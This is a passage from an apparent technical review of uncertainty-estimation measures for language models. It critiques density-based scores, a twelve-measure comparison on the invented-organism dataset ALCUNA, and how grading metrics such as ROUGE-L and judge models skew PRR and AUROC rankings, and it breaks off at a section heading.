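Their alternative, RAINPROOF, needs only the model's output probabilities. One version averages the next-token distributions over the output and finds the most similar average in a reference set, so it doesn't assume that the reference data follow a particular distribution. Another uses no reference set and measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform. For a change of subject, such as medical or parliamentary text, the best version had a detection AUROC of 0.86 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.78. For a change of language, such as Catalan given to a model trained on Spanish, the figures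 were 0.95 and 0.92, and for unfamiliar kinds of dialogue they were 0.86 and 0.84. The objection to using a single Gaussian is sound in principle, but in these tests the Mahalanobis distance, which uses one, did only slightly worse except when the subject changed.

More importantly, Darrin and colleagues tested what happens when a program discards the texts it flags. They set the threshold on the Mahalanobis distance so that the program would discard 20 per cent of the familiar sentences. They graded translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

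| | Change of subject | Change of language |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on familiar sentences | 46.9 | 60.5 |
| BLEU on unfamiliar sentences | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| Unfamiliar sentences removed | 63% | 60% |
| BLEU on all sentences, before removal | 46.2 | 50.1 |
| BLEU on all sentences, after removal | 45.4 | 55.3 |

Filtering by distance removed about the same share of unfamiliar sentences whether the subject or the language was new, but it improved quality only when the language was new. The models translated sentences on new subjects almost as well as familiar ones, so removing them helped little. When the language was new, the models often failed completely. The Spanish model sometimes just copied the Catalan sentence.

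A more flexible description of the reference set doesn't solve this problem. When the subject changed, the version of RAINPROOF that uses a reference set also removed 63 per cent of the unfamiliar sentences, and the average BLEU of those that remained fell from 43.3 to 37.4. A score based on the translation's probability removed only 24 per cent of the unfamiliar sentences but raised the BLEU of all sentences to 50.9, although the model used for that score had some extra fine-tuning.

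### Distances for each token and layer

In most later experiments on error prediction, Ren and colleagues' method did not carry over to models such as GPT-3, although they had expected it to. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested the Mahalanobis distance, the relative distance and robust density estimation on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. With one averaged vector per answer, PRR was close to or below zero on most datasets. School math problems (GSM8k) were an exception, but even there the probability of the answer worked better.

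Averaging the vectors before measuring the distance can hide unusual tokens. In the two-dimensional example above, tokens at (0, 2) and (0, −2) each score 16, but their average is (0, 0), which scores 0. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the steps:

1. The model answers a set of training questions, and a quality metric grades the answers.
2. The program keeps the hidden states of all tokens in the good answers and computes a mean and covariance for each layer of the network.
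3. For a new answer, it computes the distance of every token at every layer and averages over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. It compresses these numbers to ten features, because neighbouring layers give similar values.
5. A linear regression, trained on graded answers, predicts the quality of the new answer from these features. One version also uses the answer's probability.

Using only good answers in the second step improved the PRR of the average distance without the regression by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on a set of medical questions. The distance usually worked better at the middle layers than at the last one.

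For Llama, the regression on relative distances gave these PRRs:

| Dataset | Probability of the answer | Semantic entropy | Distances only | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GSM8k | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
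| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Adding the distances to the probability raised the average PRR over these six datasets from 0.46 to 0.58. The gain came almost entirely from MMLU, GSM8k and TruthfulQA. On trivia, the distances alone were far worse than the probability and added almost nothing to it. For Gemma, the average gain was smaller, from 0.55 to 0.61. PRR again rose on GSM8k and TruthfulQA, but the gain on MMLU disappeared because Gemma's probabilities already had a PRR of 0.78 there.

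The regression learns from graded answers which layers matter and in which direction, so a large distance at some layer can even be treated as a sign that the answer is correct. These figures are therefore not evidence that distance from familiar text predicts errors by itself. The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because semantic entropy and the probability of the answer don't use graded examples.

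The method added 5 to 8 per cent to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that sampled five more answers added at least 315 per cent. It requires access to the hidden states and a few hundred graded answers. On most datasets, 200 to 500 training examples worked nearly as well as several thousand.

### Datasets left out of the training

A regression trained on graded answers may fail on questions of a different kind. To test this, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on 400 examples from each of ten datasets and applied it to the eleventh. They also tested a hybrid score, which ranks answers by probability alone when the distance-based score is low and otherwise mixes the two rankings. The PRRs for Llama on three of the datasets were:

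| Measure | Training data | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | None | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Distances and probability | Same dataset | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Distances and probability | Other datasets | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Hybrid | Same dataset | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Hybrid | Other datasets | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Classifier on hidden states | Same dataset | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
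| Classifier on hidden states | Other datasets | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.10 |

The classifier trained directly on hidden states became useless on new datasets, so distances seem to be a more stable basis for prediction. The regression with probability still lost most of its value on TruthfulQA and did worse there than the probability alone. The hybrid was the most robust, partly because it can fall back on the probability. On TruthfulQA and the medical questions, its PRR was within 0.01 of the probability's, so the distances added almost nothing.

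The hybrid's best result was on MMLU, although none of its training data was multiple-choice. It did better there than when it was trained on MMLU itself. This is hard to explain as successful generalization, and together with the lack of a gain for Gemma, it suggests that the MMLU results depend heavily on the details of the setup. Vazhentsev and colleagues advise caution outside the training datasets.

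The regression was not fitted on the left-out datasets, but their content may have been familiar to Llama. A later comparison used questions about invented entities, which are a stricter test.

### Familiar compared with what?

A density score measures how familiar a text is relative to a chosen reference set, which need not be the model's training data. Agnimo and colleagues fit their density measures to the training split of each test dataset, so a low score means that an answer resembles others for the same task. In the method of Vazhentsev and colleagues, a low score means that an answer resembles the model's own good answers. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how models handle harder versions of a problem, uses a narrower set that contains only the variations of the problem that the model answered correctly. The same text can therefore be close to one of these sets and far from another, even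 though the model has not changed.

The common description of density measures as epistemic therefore holds only in part. They fit the definition of epistemic uncertainty as distance from the training data if the reference set represents that data well. They also have an advantage over entropy, because a question with several right answers can raise entropy without lying far from the reference set. But a model can lack a fact about an ordinary subject. "Stockholm" is as typical an answer to a trivia question as "Helsinki", so a distance fitted on trivia is unlikely to separate them.

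## Twelve measures compared on familiar questions and on invented entities

Most experiments so far concentrate on one or two families of measures, and few use questions that must be new to the model. In November 2025, researchers published a comparison of twelve measures from all four families on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. They concluded that token-probability measures work best on familiar questions, and density-based measures and P(True) on unfamiliar ones. They considered semantic-consistency measures reliable on both, though not always the best choice.

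The scores in the comparison support only part of this claim. If it were entirely correct, a user could choose a measure just by knowing what kind of question to expect.

### The model, the questions and the graders

The researchers used a single model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023. They took familiar questions from CoQA, which has questions about a passage, and bAbI, which has very short stories with simple questions. In a story in the style of bAbI, Mary might go to the kitchen and John to the garden, and the question might be where Mary is. According to *LM-Polygraph*, a CoQA passage has 271 tokens on average and its answers 2.7, while a bAbI story has 31 tokens and its answer is a single token.

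For unfamiliar questions, the researchers used ALCUNA, a question set about invented organisms. They treated CoQA and bAbI as tests of aleatoric uncertainty and ALCUNA as a test of epistemic uncertainty.

The twelve measures included maximum sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy, Monte Carlo sequence entropy, semantic entropy, P(True), the Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation. The researchers graded the answers with ROUGE-L and with BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a small language model computes for the words of the answer and of the reference. Two judge models, Gemma and Vicuna, and people also scored the answers. The researchers then computed a PRR for each combination of measure, dataset and grading method.

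### How ALCUNA invents an organism

Yin, Huang and Wan (2023), in *ALCUNA*, wanted questions about things that no model could have met in training. Recent news would serve for a while, but the next model may have trained on it, and many developers don't publish their training data. Yin and colleagues therefore generated new organisms from the Encyclopedia of Life, an online database with about 2.4 million entries and 13.6 million recorded properties. Their program works as follows:

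1. It picks a group of related organisms, such as the camels, and one member of the group as the parent, such as the alpaca. The other members are the siblings.
2. The new organism gets all the properties that the whole group shares, and a random selection of the parent's own properties.
3. The program alters some of the parent's other properties. It adds random noise to a number, takes a description from a sibling, and replaces a related organism, such as a predator, with a relative of that organism.
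4. It leaves out the rest of the parent's properties.
5. It adds a few properties from the siblings.
6. It splits the names of the parent and siblings into fragments and joins fragments from different names.

The name "Alcuna" combines "alpaca" and "vicuna", and the dataset is named after it. In Yin and colleagues' example, the Alcuna has the same diet as an alpaca but a different body mass. It has no recorded life span, and its date of first appearance comes from the vicuna.

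The program produced 3,554 organisms with about 12 properties each. ChatGPT wrote question templates, into which the program inserted the names. In a manual check of 100 questions of each type, 98 per cent of the questions about a single property were correct, and 95 per cent of those that required several steps. The full set has 84,351 questions:

| What the question tests | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Fill in the blank |
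|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a property of the new organism | 2,459 | 4,232 | 4,625 |
| Telling the new organism from its parent | 3,487 | 34,497 | 19,698 |
| Linking the new organism to existing knowledge | 15,353 | 0 | 0 |

Questions in the last row involve a chain of relations. One asks which organism competes with the Alcuna's natural enemy. The data on the Alcuna list the jaguar as its predator, and the model has to supply the fact that jaguars compete with maned wolves.

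In the original test, the prompt lists the organism's properties before it asks the question, so the test measures how well a model uses new information. Llama-2-7b-chat still answered only 30 per cent of the questions correctly without worked examples, and 50 per cent with examples that included written reasoning. The prompt in the 2025 comparison contains only the question, so the model cannot look up the answer.

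A model can often make a good guess about an invented organism, however, because much of the biology is familiar. For example, *Bainvillevillea spinosa* has a name like that of the bougainvillea, and it is a woody, evergreen land plant that produces oxygen. A model that has never seen the name could still infer the plant's habitat correctly. A model can also answer a yes-or-no question, the most common form in the dataset, correctly by luck.

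The same resemblance can mislead a model. Yin and colleagues found that every model they tested except ChatGPT had more trouble telling an invented organism from its parent when the two shared more properties. Names that differed from the parent's by one character caused slightly more confusion than random strings. When the prompt gives no properties at all, a model may describe the alpaca and assign that description high probability.

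### The scores behind the conclusion

These are the PRRs that matter most for the researchers' conclusion:

| Questions | Grader | Measure | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Gemma | Mean token entropy (highest) | 0.419 |
| bAbI | Gemma | Maximum sequence probability (highest) | 0.418 |
| ALCUNA | Gemma | Mahalanobis distance (highest) | 0.414 |
| ALCUNA | Gemma | P(True) | −0.032 |
| ALCUNA | Vicuna | P(True) | −0.752 |
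| ALCUNA | People | Mean token entropy | 0.711 |
| ALCUNA | People | Perplexity | 0.658 |
| ALCUNA | People | Semantic entropy | 0.647 |
| ALCUNA | People | Mahalanobis distance | 0.334 |
| ALCUNA | People | P(True) | 0.334 |

The first three rows fit the conclusion well. When Gemma grades the answers, a token-probability measure performs best on each familiar dataset, and a density-based measure performs best on the invented organisms.

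The result on ALCUNA reverses when people grade the answers. Mean token entropy and perplexity, both token-probability measures, then have about twice the PRR of the Mahalanobis distance. If a judge model is meant to approximate human grades, those grades should count for more than Gemma's, although people graded only some of the answers.

The claim about P(True) is even weaker. With Gemma as the judge, P(True) was no better than random rejection, and with Vicuna it was much worse. The researchers write that it can't be considered an effective method on ALCUNA, but that it beat more of the other measures there than it did on CoQA and bAbI. From this they suggest that language models may be better at estimating their own epistemic uncertainty than their aleatoric uncertainty. But in their summary they describe P(True) as superior on unfamiliar questions, so someone who read only the summary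 would probably expect it to be useful.

### Which parts of the conclusion hold

The finding that token-probability measures work on familiar questions is the most secure, because *LM-Polygraph* had already reported it for nearly the same model. It tested Llama-2-7b without chat training on the same two datasets, with ROUGE-L as the quality metric:

| Measure | CoQA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.44 | 0.43 |
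| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| P(True) | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Robust density estimation | −0.01 | 0.30 |

Token-probability measures are at or near the top on both datasets, but it is less certain which of them is best. Mean token entropy led on CoQA in the 2025 comparison, but here it is well behind maximum sequence probability.

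The other half of the rule, that these measures lose their advantage on unfamiliar questions, has little support. The human grades on ALCUNA contradict it, as does the researchers' own conclusion that the most effective measures there were the Mahalanobis distance and Monte Carlo sequence entropy, another token-probability measure. This fits the view of Sychev and colleagues that entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge.

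The Mahalanobis distance did carry some information about answer quality on ALCUNA, since its PRR was clearly positive with both Gemma and human graders. But the results don't show that it is especially suited to unfamiliar questions. The researchers report that it also did well on bAbI, a familiar dataset, which is consistent with the figures in *LM-Polygraph*. With ROUGE-L as the quality metric, robust density estimation reached a PRR of 0.403 on CoQA, against −0.01 in *LM-Polygraph*. Chat training, prompts or settings could explain the difference. Neither figure fits a simple rule, since 0.403 is about as high as the best density result on unfamiliar questions, and −0.01 shows that the advantage can easily disappear.

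The results support the conclusion about semantic consistency reasonably well. Semantic entropy was consistently among the top four measures on ALCUNA, did well on CoQA, and had a PRR of 0.647 with human graders. It was less effective on bAbI, where grouping answers by meaning helps little because they are only one word long.

The safer findings are therefore that token-probability measures and semantic entropy were useful on both kinds of question, and that the Mahalanobis distance was sometimes useful on both. The finding that different families of measures suit different kinds of question depends on trusting Gemma's grades over people's.

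### Familiar questions do not isolate aleatoric uncertainty

The researchers also conclude, more theoretically, that token-probability measures are best for aleatoric uncertainty and density-based measures for epistemic uncertainty. This follows only if the errors on CoQA and bAbI are mainly aleatoric and those on ALCUNA are mainly epistemic.

The assumption fails for bAbI. If a story says that Mary went to the kitchen and has not moved since, there is one right answer to where she is, and the story contains everything needed to find it. A model that answers "garden" has made a mistake that a better model would avoid, so the uncertainty is epistemic by definition. Such mistakes were common. Llama-2-7b averaged a ROUGE-L of only 0.36 on bAbI in *LM-Polygraph*, although every reference answer is one word. The success of maximum sequence probability on bAbI is therefore evidence that it can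 detect a kind of epistemic uncertainty.

CoQA is a better candidate, because its answers are free text and a question can often have several acceptable ones. But a low grade can also come from the model misreading the passage, and PRR does not distinguish between the two causes.

The uncertainty in ALCUNA is not purely epistemic either, because some of its questions, such as those about where an organism lives, have several right answers. Yin and colleagues accept any of them, so even a model with complete information about the organism would have to choose among them.

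The labels probably seemed natural because of how people usually describe the measures. *LM-Polygraph* states that density-based methods are known to capture only epistemic uncertainty and so can't spot ambiguous questions of a familiar kind. To a reader who already accepts this, a high score for the Mahalanobis distance on ALCUNA looks like confirmation. Testing the claim would require questions whose source of uncertainty is known independently, such as ambiguous questions about facts the model has been shown to know.

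It is also still hard to know what is familiar to a language model. For this reason, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests its measure of epistemic uncertainty on image classification instead. ALCUNA partly avoids the problem because its organisms are invented, so nobody could have written about them before the dataset was created. However, the dataset has been public since 2023, and later models may have trained on it. Llama 2 could not have, because it is older than the dataset.

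### The passage in the prompt

The familiar and unfamiliar questions differ in another way that could produce the same results. On CoQA and bAbI, the prompt includes the passage or story that contains the answer. On ALCUNA, it contains only the question. The design covers two of four possible combinations:

| | Passage in the prompt | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | CoQA and bAbI | Not tested |
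| Invented subject | Not tested | ALCUNA |

The model has to find and copy the right words when it is given a passage, and remember or guess when it isn't. A difference between the two tested cells could come from either change or from both.

Earlier experiments give some idea of what result would fill the empty cell for familiar subjects. On TriviaQA, where the model has no passage to read, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that distances alone were a far weaker measure of uncertainty than the probability of the answer. So removing the passage is not enough to give distances an advantage, at least for that model.

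The other missing combination, invented organisms with a passage, would be easy to test because the original ALCUNA prompt already includes each organism's properties. If the Mahalanobis distance beat token probabilities there too, the organisms' novelty would be a more likely explanation for the result than the missing passage.

### What happens when the model admits ignorance

The researchers' grading scheme gives "I don't know" the best quality score, because a model that has never heard of an organism should say so. Yin and colleagues instead count it as an incorrect response. Rewarding the admission makes sense for judging how helpful or honest an answer is, but it causes problems for testing a measure of uncertainty.

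Suppose a model replies to ten questions about invented organisms. It says "I don't know" four times and makes up an answer six times. The refusals have quality 1, and the made-up answers, which are all wrong, have quality 0.

- Measure A gives the refusals the lowest uncertainty, because "I don't know" is a stock phrase with high token probabilities. Its PRR is 1.
- Measure B gives the refusals the highest uncertainty, because the model really does lack the knowledge and is least sure on those four questions. Its PRR is −0.85.

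Measure B arguably describes the model's state better. Its score is very poor because the grader gives credit for the reply, while the measure responds to the lack of knowledge behind it. Measure A only needs to recognize a common phrase and requires no information about what the model knows.

We can't tell from the PRRs alone how much this affected the comparison, but refusals are common enough to matter. In Yin and colleagues' test of four models, between 17 and 21 per cent of the incorrect responses were refusals, even with the properties in the prompt. The effect could help explain why token-probability measures did so well with human graders. It could also have hurt P(True), which would require asking the model whether "I don't know" is a true answer to a question about an organism's habitat. That question has no clear meaning, so the model could reasonably give "true" a low probability.

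Mistakes by the judge models may also have hurt P(True). The researchers show a case from ALCUNA in which the model's answer was wrong and P(True) correctly gave it a high uncertainty, but the judge model gave the answer a high grade. PRR counts this as an error by P(True). A single case can't show how often this happened, but it means that the score of −0.752 partly reflects Vicuna's grading, and how well P(True) works on these questions remains unknown.

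### Distance from which reference set?

A density-based measure needs a reference set, and the choice of that set is crucial when testing on unfamiliar questions. The comparison adapted the *LM-Polygraph* software. In its own published experiments, *LM-Polygraph* fitted each density measure on 1,000 random examples from the training set of the dataset used for testing.

On ALCUNA, this procedure would fit the reference Gaussian on questions about invented organisms, so a low distance would mean that a reply resembles other replies about such organisms. The test questions would be out-of-distribution for the language model but not for the measure. Fitting the Gaussian on CoQA or trivia would instead test whether distance from familiar material indicates a bad answer.

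Even with a familiar reference set, the novelty of the organisms does not easily explain the result. Every ALCUNA question is about an invented organism, so a measure that detected this perfectly would give all of them high uncertainty, which would not help to rank good replies above bad ones. The PRR of 0.414 must therefore come from differences among the ALCUNA questions.

The form of the question is one such difference. Suppose a test set has 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the model gets 50 right by guessing, and 100 fill-in-the-blank questions, of which it gets 10 right. A measure that gave every yes-or-no question a lower uncertainty than every fill-in question, with random order within each group, would have a PRR of about 0.38, although it would contain no information about what the model knows. A distance between hidden states could behave like this measure, since hidden states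 could easily differ between "yes" and the name of a river. Refusals could have a similar effect, since they also differ from other replies in wording and length.

Computing a separate PRR for each form of question would show whether this explains the result. Mixing real and invented organisms in one test would also help, because recognizing unfamiliar material is only useful when some of the material is familiar.

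Other evidence gives little reason to expect density-based measures to do better in general on invented subjects. Agnimo and colleagues (2026) compared 46 measures on tasks that included questions about nonexistent entities, using the same Llama model and two others. The Mahalanobis distance was among the five weakest in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

### How much weight the figures can bear

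People graded only a subsample of the answers, so chance could account for some of the differences between measures. For example, if people graded 50 answers and half were good, a measure that ranked the answers at random would have an average PRR of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The gap between two such measures would have a standard deviation of 0.28. With 200 answers, these standard deviations would be 0.10 and 0.14.

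Mean token entropy and the Mahalanobis distance differ by 0.38 on ALCUNA. That gap would be unremarkable with 50 graded answers and fairly convincing with 200, though this is only a rough guide because the calculation assumes measures that carry no information. The gap of 0.01 between perplexity and semantic entropy is too small to be meaningful with either number of answers.

The Mahalanobis distance and P(True) have identical scores, which is also a reason for caution. Two measures that work so differently would seldom have the same PRR to three decimal places on a large set of answers. A tie is more likely on a small sample, or one with very few bad answers, because the PRR can then take fewer possible values.

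Margins of error would help readers judge such differences, and they can vary widely between datasets. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports one for each result. For a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, maximum sequence probability had an AUROC of 61.8 per cent on one benchmark, with a margin of 0.7 points, and 58.5 per cent on another, with a margin of 5.4 points. The second margin is too wide to distinguish most of the measures from one another.

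The researchers acknowledge that using only one dataset of unfamiliar questions is a limitation, and they plan to add more. ALCUNA covers only biology, and its invented organisms and their names are designed to resemble real ones. The measures might rank differently on questions about an invented company or a recent election, because a model would have different information on which to base its guesses.

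Another limitation is the model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which was more than two years old when the comparison appeared. Newer models differ from it in accuracy, in how readily they decline to answer, and in how chat training has changed their probabilities. The researchers name Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, as the next one to test, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison on a newer model yet.

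ALCUNA would allow a cleaner version of the experiment, because every invented organism has a real parent. A researcher could use the same template to ask about the body mass of the alpaca and of the Alcuna, without providing a passage for either. The form and subject of the question would then be the same, and only the model's knowledge would differ. The density measures could use a separate set of real organisms as their reference, and the results could list refusals separately from attempted answers. In most pairs, a measure that responds to missing knowledge should give higher uncertainty for the invented organism than for its real parent, whatever the model replies.

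## How the choice of answer-quality metric changes the ranking

On ALCUNA, the ranking of the uncertainty measures changed when people graded the answers instead of a judge model. This can happen on any dataset, because PRR and AUROC both compare uncertainty scores with grades, so an error in the grades can look like a strength or weakness of the measure.

### Four ways to grade an answer

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common, in the same order but with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer. Recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, combines them:

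F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "ten feet high" and the model answers "The flower arrangements were ten feet high." Recall is 1, because the answer contains all three words of the reference. Precision is 3/7, because only three of the answer's seven words are in the reference. F1 is therefore 0.6, although the answer is fully correct.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct? |
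|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten feet high" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "Two feet high" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | No |
| "The flower arrangements were ten feet high" | 0.43 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| "They were two, five or ten feet high" | 0.38 | 1 | 0.55 | No |

The wrong answer "Two feet high" gets a higher F1 than the correct sentence. Recall alone would not penalize length, but it would give a perfect score to the last answer, which lists several guesses.

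The cut-off for counting an answer as right matters a great deal when the reference answer is short. If the reference is "Helsinki", the answer "Helsinki hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics" has an F1 of 2/7, or 0.29. It counts as wrong with a cut-off of 0.3 and as right with a cut-off of 0.1.

BERTScore replaces exact word matches with degrees of similarity. A small language model called BERT computes a vector for every token in both texts. Precision is the average similarity between each token in the answer and the closest token in the reference. Recall is the average similarity between each token in the reference and the closest token in the answer. This method tolerates synonyms, but extra words can still lower the score. For example, if the reference is "ten feet high", the word "flower" in an answer has no close match.

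A judge model grades an answer using the question, the reference and an instruction, and the grade can change with the instruction. Farquhar and colleagues asked their judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) has the judge mark partly correct answers as false. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the answer "1998" would probably fail under that instruction but might pass under a more lenient one.

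Researchers usually judge the other grading methods against human grades, but human graders don't always agree. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people grade the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

### How a shared length bias gives undeserved credit

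Some uncertainty measures also depend on length. Maximum sequence probability, for example, tends to assign high uncertainty to long answers. If the quality metric also gives long answers low scores, the two will agree for a reason unrelated to correctness.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to questions with three-word references. Fifty answers are three-word phrases and fifty are ten-word sentences, and half of each group is correct. The wrong answers share no words with the references. The correct sentences have a ROUGE-L F1 of 6/13, or about 0.46, so with a cut-off of 0.5 they are marked wrong, and only the 25 correct phrases are marked correct.

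| Measure | AUROC with true grades | AUROC with ROUGE-L grades |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the answer | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Perfect measure (0 for right answers, 1 for wrong ones) | 1.00 | 0.83 |

With ROUGE-L grades, a word count looks exactly as good as a perfect measure, although it contains no information about which answers are right.

### Random errors and shared biases

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that errors in the grades affect AUROC in two different ways. Let *A* be the true AUROC of a measure. Let *α* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *β* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares an answer marked right with an answer marked wrong, and there are four possibilities for what the two answers really are:

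| Answer marked right | Answer marked wrong | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | *αβ* | *A* |
| Right | Right | *α*(1 − *β*) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *α*)*β* | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − *α*)(1 − *β*) | 1 − *A* |

The last column assumes that the grading errors are random. This means that among answers that are really right, the metric's mistakes have no relation to the uncertainty score, and likewise among answers that are really wrong. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

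Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*α* + *β* − 1)(*A* − 0.5)

Random errors move every measure's AUROC towards 0.5. If *α* and *β* are both 0.9, for example, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The order of the measures stays the same as long as *α* + *β* is greater than 1, because *α* and *β* are the same for all measures. With few answers, chance can still change the order.

The assumption behind the last column does not hold if the metric and the uncertainty measure share a bias. If the metric tends to accept wrong answers that have low uncertainty and reject right answers that have high uncertainty, the answer marked right is more likely to have the lower uncertainty in all four rows. The measured AUROC is then higher than the formula predicts, by an amount that depends on the uncertainty measure, so the ranking of the measures can change.

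Both effects occur in the example with 100 answers. The perfect measure doesn't depend on length, so the errors are random with respect to it. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 2/3, the formula gives 0.83. For the word count, the formula gives 0.50, and the other 0.33 of its score comes entirely from the shared bias.

Santilli and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias makes the measured AUROC higher than the true one. Their inequality shows only that the measured AUROC is higher than it would be with random errors, so a shared bias could raise a good measure's AUROC and still leave it below the true value. The conclusion about rankings holds either way, and it also applies to other biases. For example, rare words in an answer can raise its uncertainty and also reduce its overlap with the reference.

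### Seven quality metrics on the same answers

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues varied only the quality metric. They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) on four question sets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA). The models answered in one brief, complete sentence. The researchers compared eight uncertainty measures under seven quality metrics, including ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a Qwen2.5-72B judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to assess whether two texts agree in content.

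The ranking of the uncertainty measures changed with the answer-quality metric, and sequence probability, perplexity and classifiers trained on hidden states moved the most. Two baselines that only counted tokens or characters gave the clearest sign of a length bias. They were competitive with real uncertainty measures under the metrics based on word overlap or vector similarity, but came last under the judge model and AlignScore.

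Four people also graded each of 450 answers from the Qwen model. Grades from the judge model and AlignScore matched theirs most closely, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1. Most of the other metrics matched the human grades poorly, partly because their results depended strongly on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets. AlignScore separated right from wrong answers about equally well at every length, while ROUGE-L F1 favoured short ones. This is expected, since a metric that compares meanings should not penalise an answer for being a complete sentence. However, the human grades covered answers from only one model, which belongs to the same family as the judge.

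Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias inflated sequence probability's ranking in *LM-Polygraph*, which relied on ROUGE-L and BERTScore. This weakens the evidence from that benchmark for token-probability measures on familiar questions. But such measures also ranked first on CoQA and bAbI when Gemma graded the answers in the 2025 comparison, so the finding doesn't depend on ROUGE-L alone.

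### Choosing a metric that favours one measure

If rankings depend on the metric, a researcher can make a measure look better by choosing the metric after seeing the results. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested how large this effect could be in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They first ranked the measures using an average over many judge models, then searched for the quality metric and settings that ranked each measure highest. The table shows how often some of the measures were among the top three in question-answering experiments.

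| Measure | Average over judges | Most favourable metric |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0% | 19% |

Choosing a favourable answer-quality metric could move G-NLL from well behind length-normalized semantic entropy to slightly ahead of that measure's best result. It could also move perplexity from rarely ranking in the top three to ranking there almost half the time. These are upper limits because they assume that someone searches for the most favourable metric, but an honest researcher could pick a favourable one by accident.

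Answer length did surprisingly well even with the average over judges, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that it came last under judge models. The prompts and models differed. Length may also sometimes be a real sign of doubt, as Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest that a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. A measure that depends on length therefore doesn't always benefit from a bias.

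The quality metrics also disagreed about individual answers. ROUGE and BLEU, which both count matching words, differed considerably from each other and from the judges, partly because of a technical fault. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU matches sequences of up to four. The usual software gives a score of zero if either text is shorter than the longest sequence the metric matches, so the answer "Helsinki" gets zero even when the reference is "Helsinki". Many reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words.

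AlignScore agreed with neither the judges nor the word-overlap metrics, although it had matched human grades well in the other study. Ielanskyi and colleagues used its default settings and think adjusting them might help.

### Averaging over several judges

As a remedy, Ielanskyi and colleagues grade the answers with several judges, calculate the AUROC for each judge and average the results. The judges differ in model, prompt and sampling temperature. The researchers used models from the Llama 3, Qwen and DeepSeek families and prompted them to judge either whether the answer meant the same as the reference or whether it was correct. All the grading cost about $40.

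With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measure's AUROC was as high as 0.04, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.08 in either direction. That margin is as large as many published differences between measures. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further.

The halving is weaker evidence than it looks because it follows from how Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated it. They repeatedly drew judges at random from a fixed set, with replacement, and averaged their AUROCs. The standard deviation of such an average always falls with the square root of the number of draws, so averaging four draws halves it whatever the judges are like. Averaging evens out differences between judges, but it doesn't remove a mistake they all make.

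COLLIE is a set of writing tasks with strict constraints, and a program can check exactly whether a text meets them. A correct text may have nothing in common with the reference text, so judge models asked whether the two meant the same could not reliably identify correct texts. Only the largest judges, with a more general prompt, ranked the uncertainty measures much as the exact check did. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend including tasks with exact checks, such as programming problems with automatic tests.

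### Judge errors in 2026 studies

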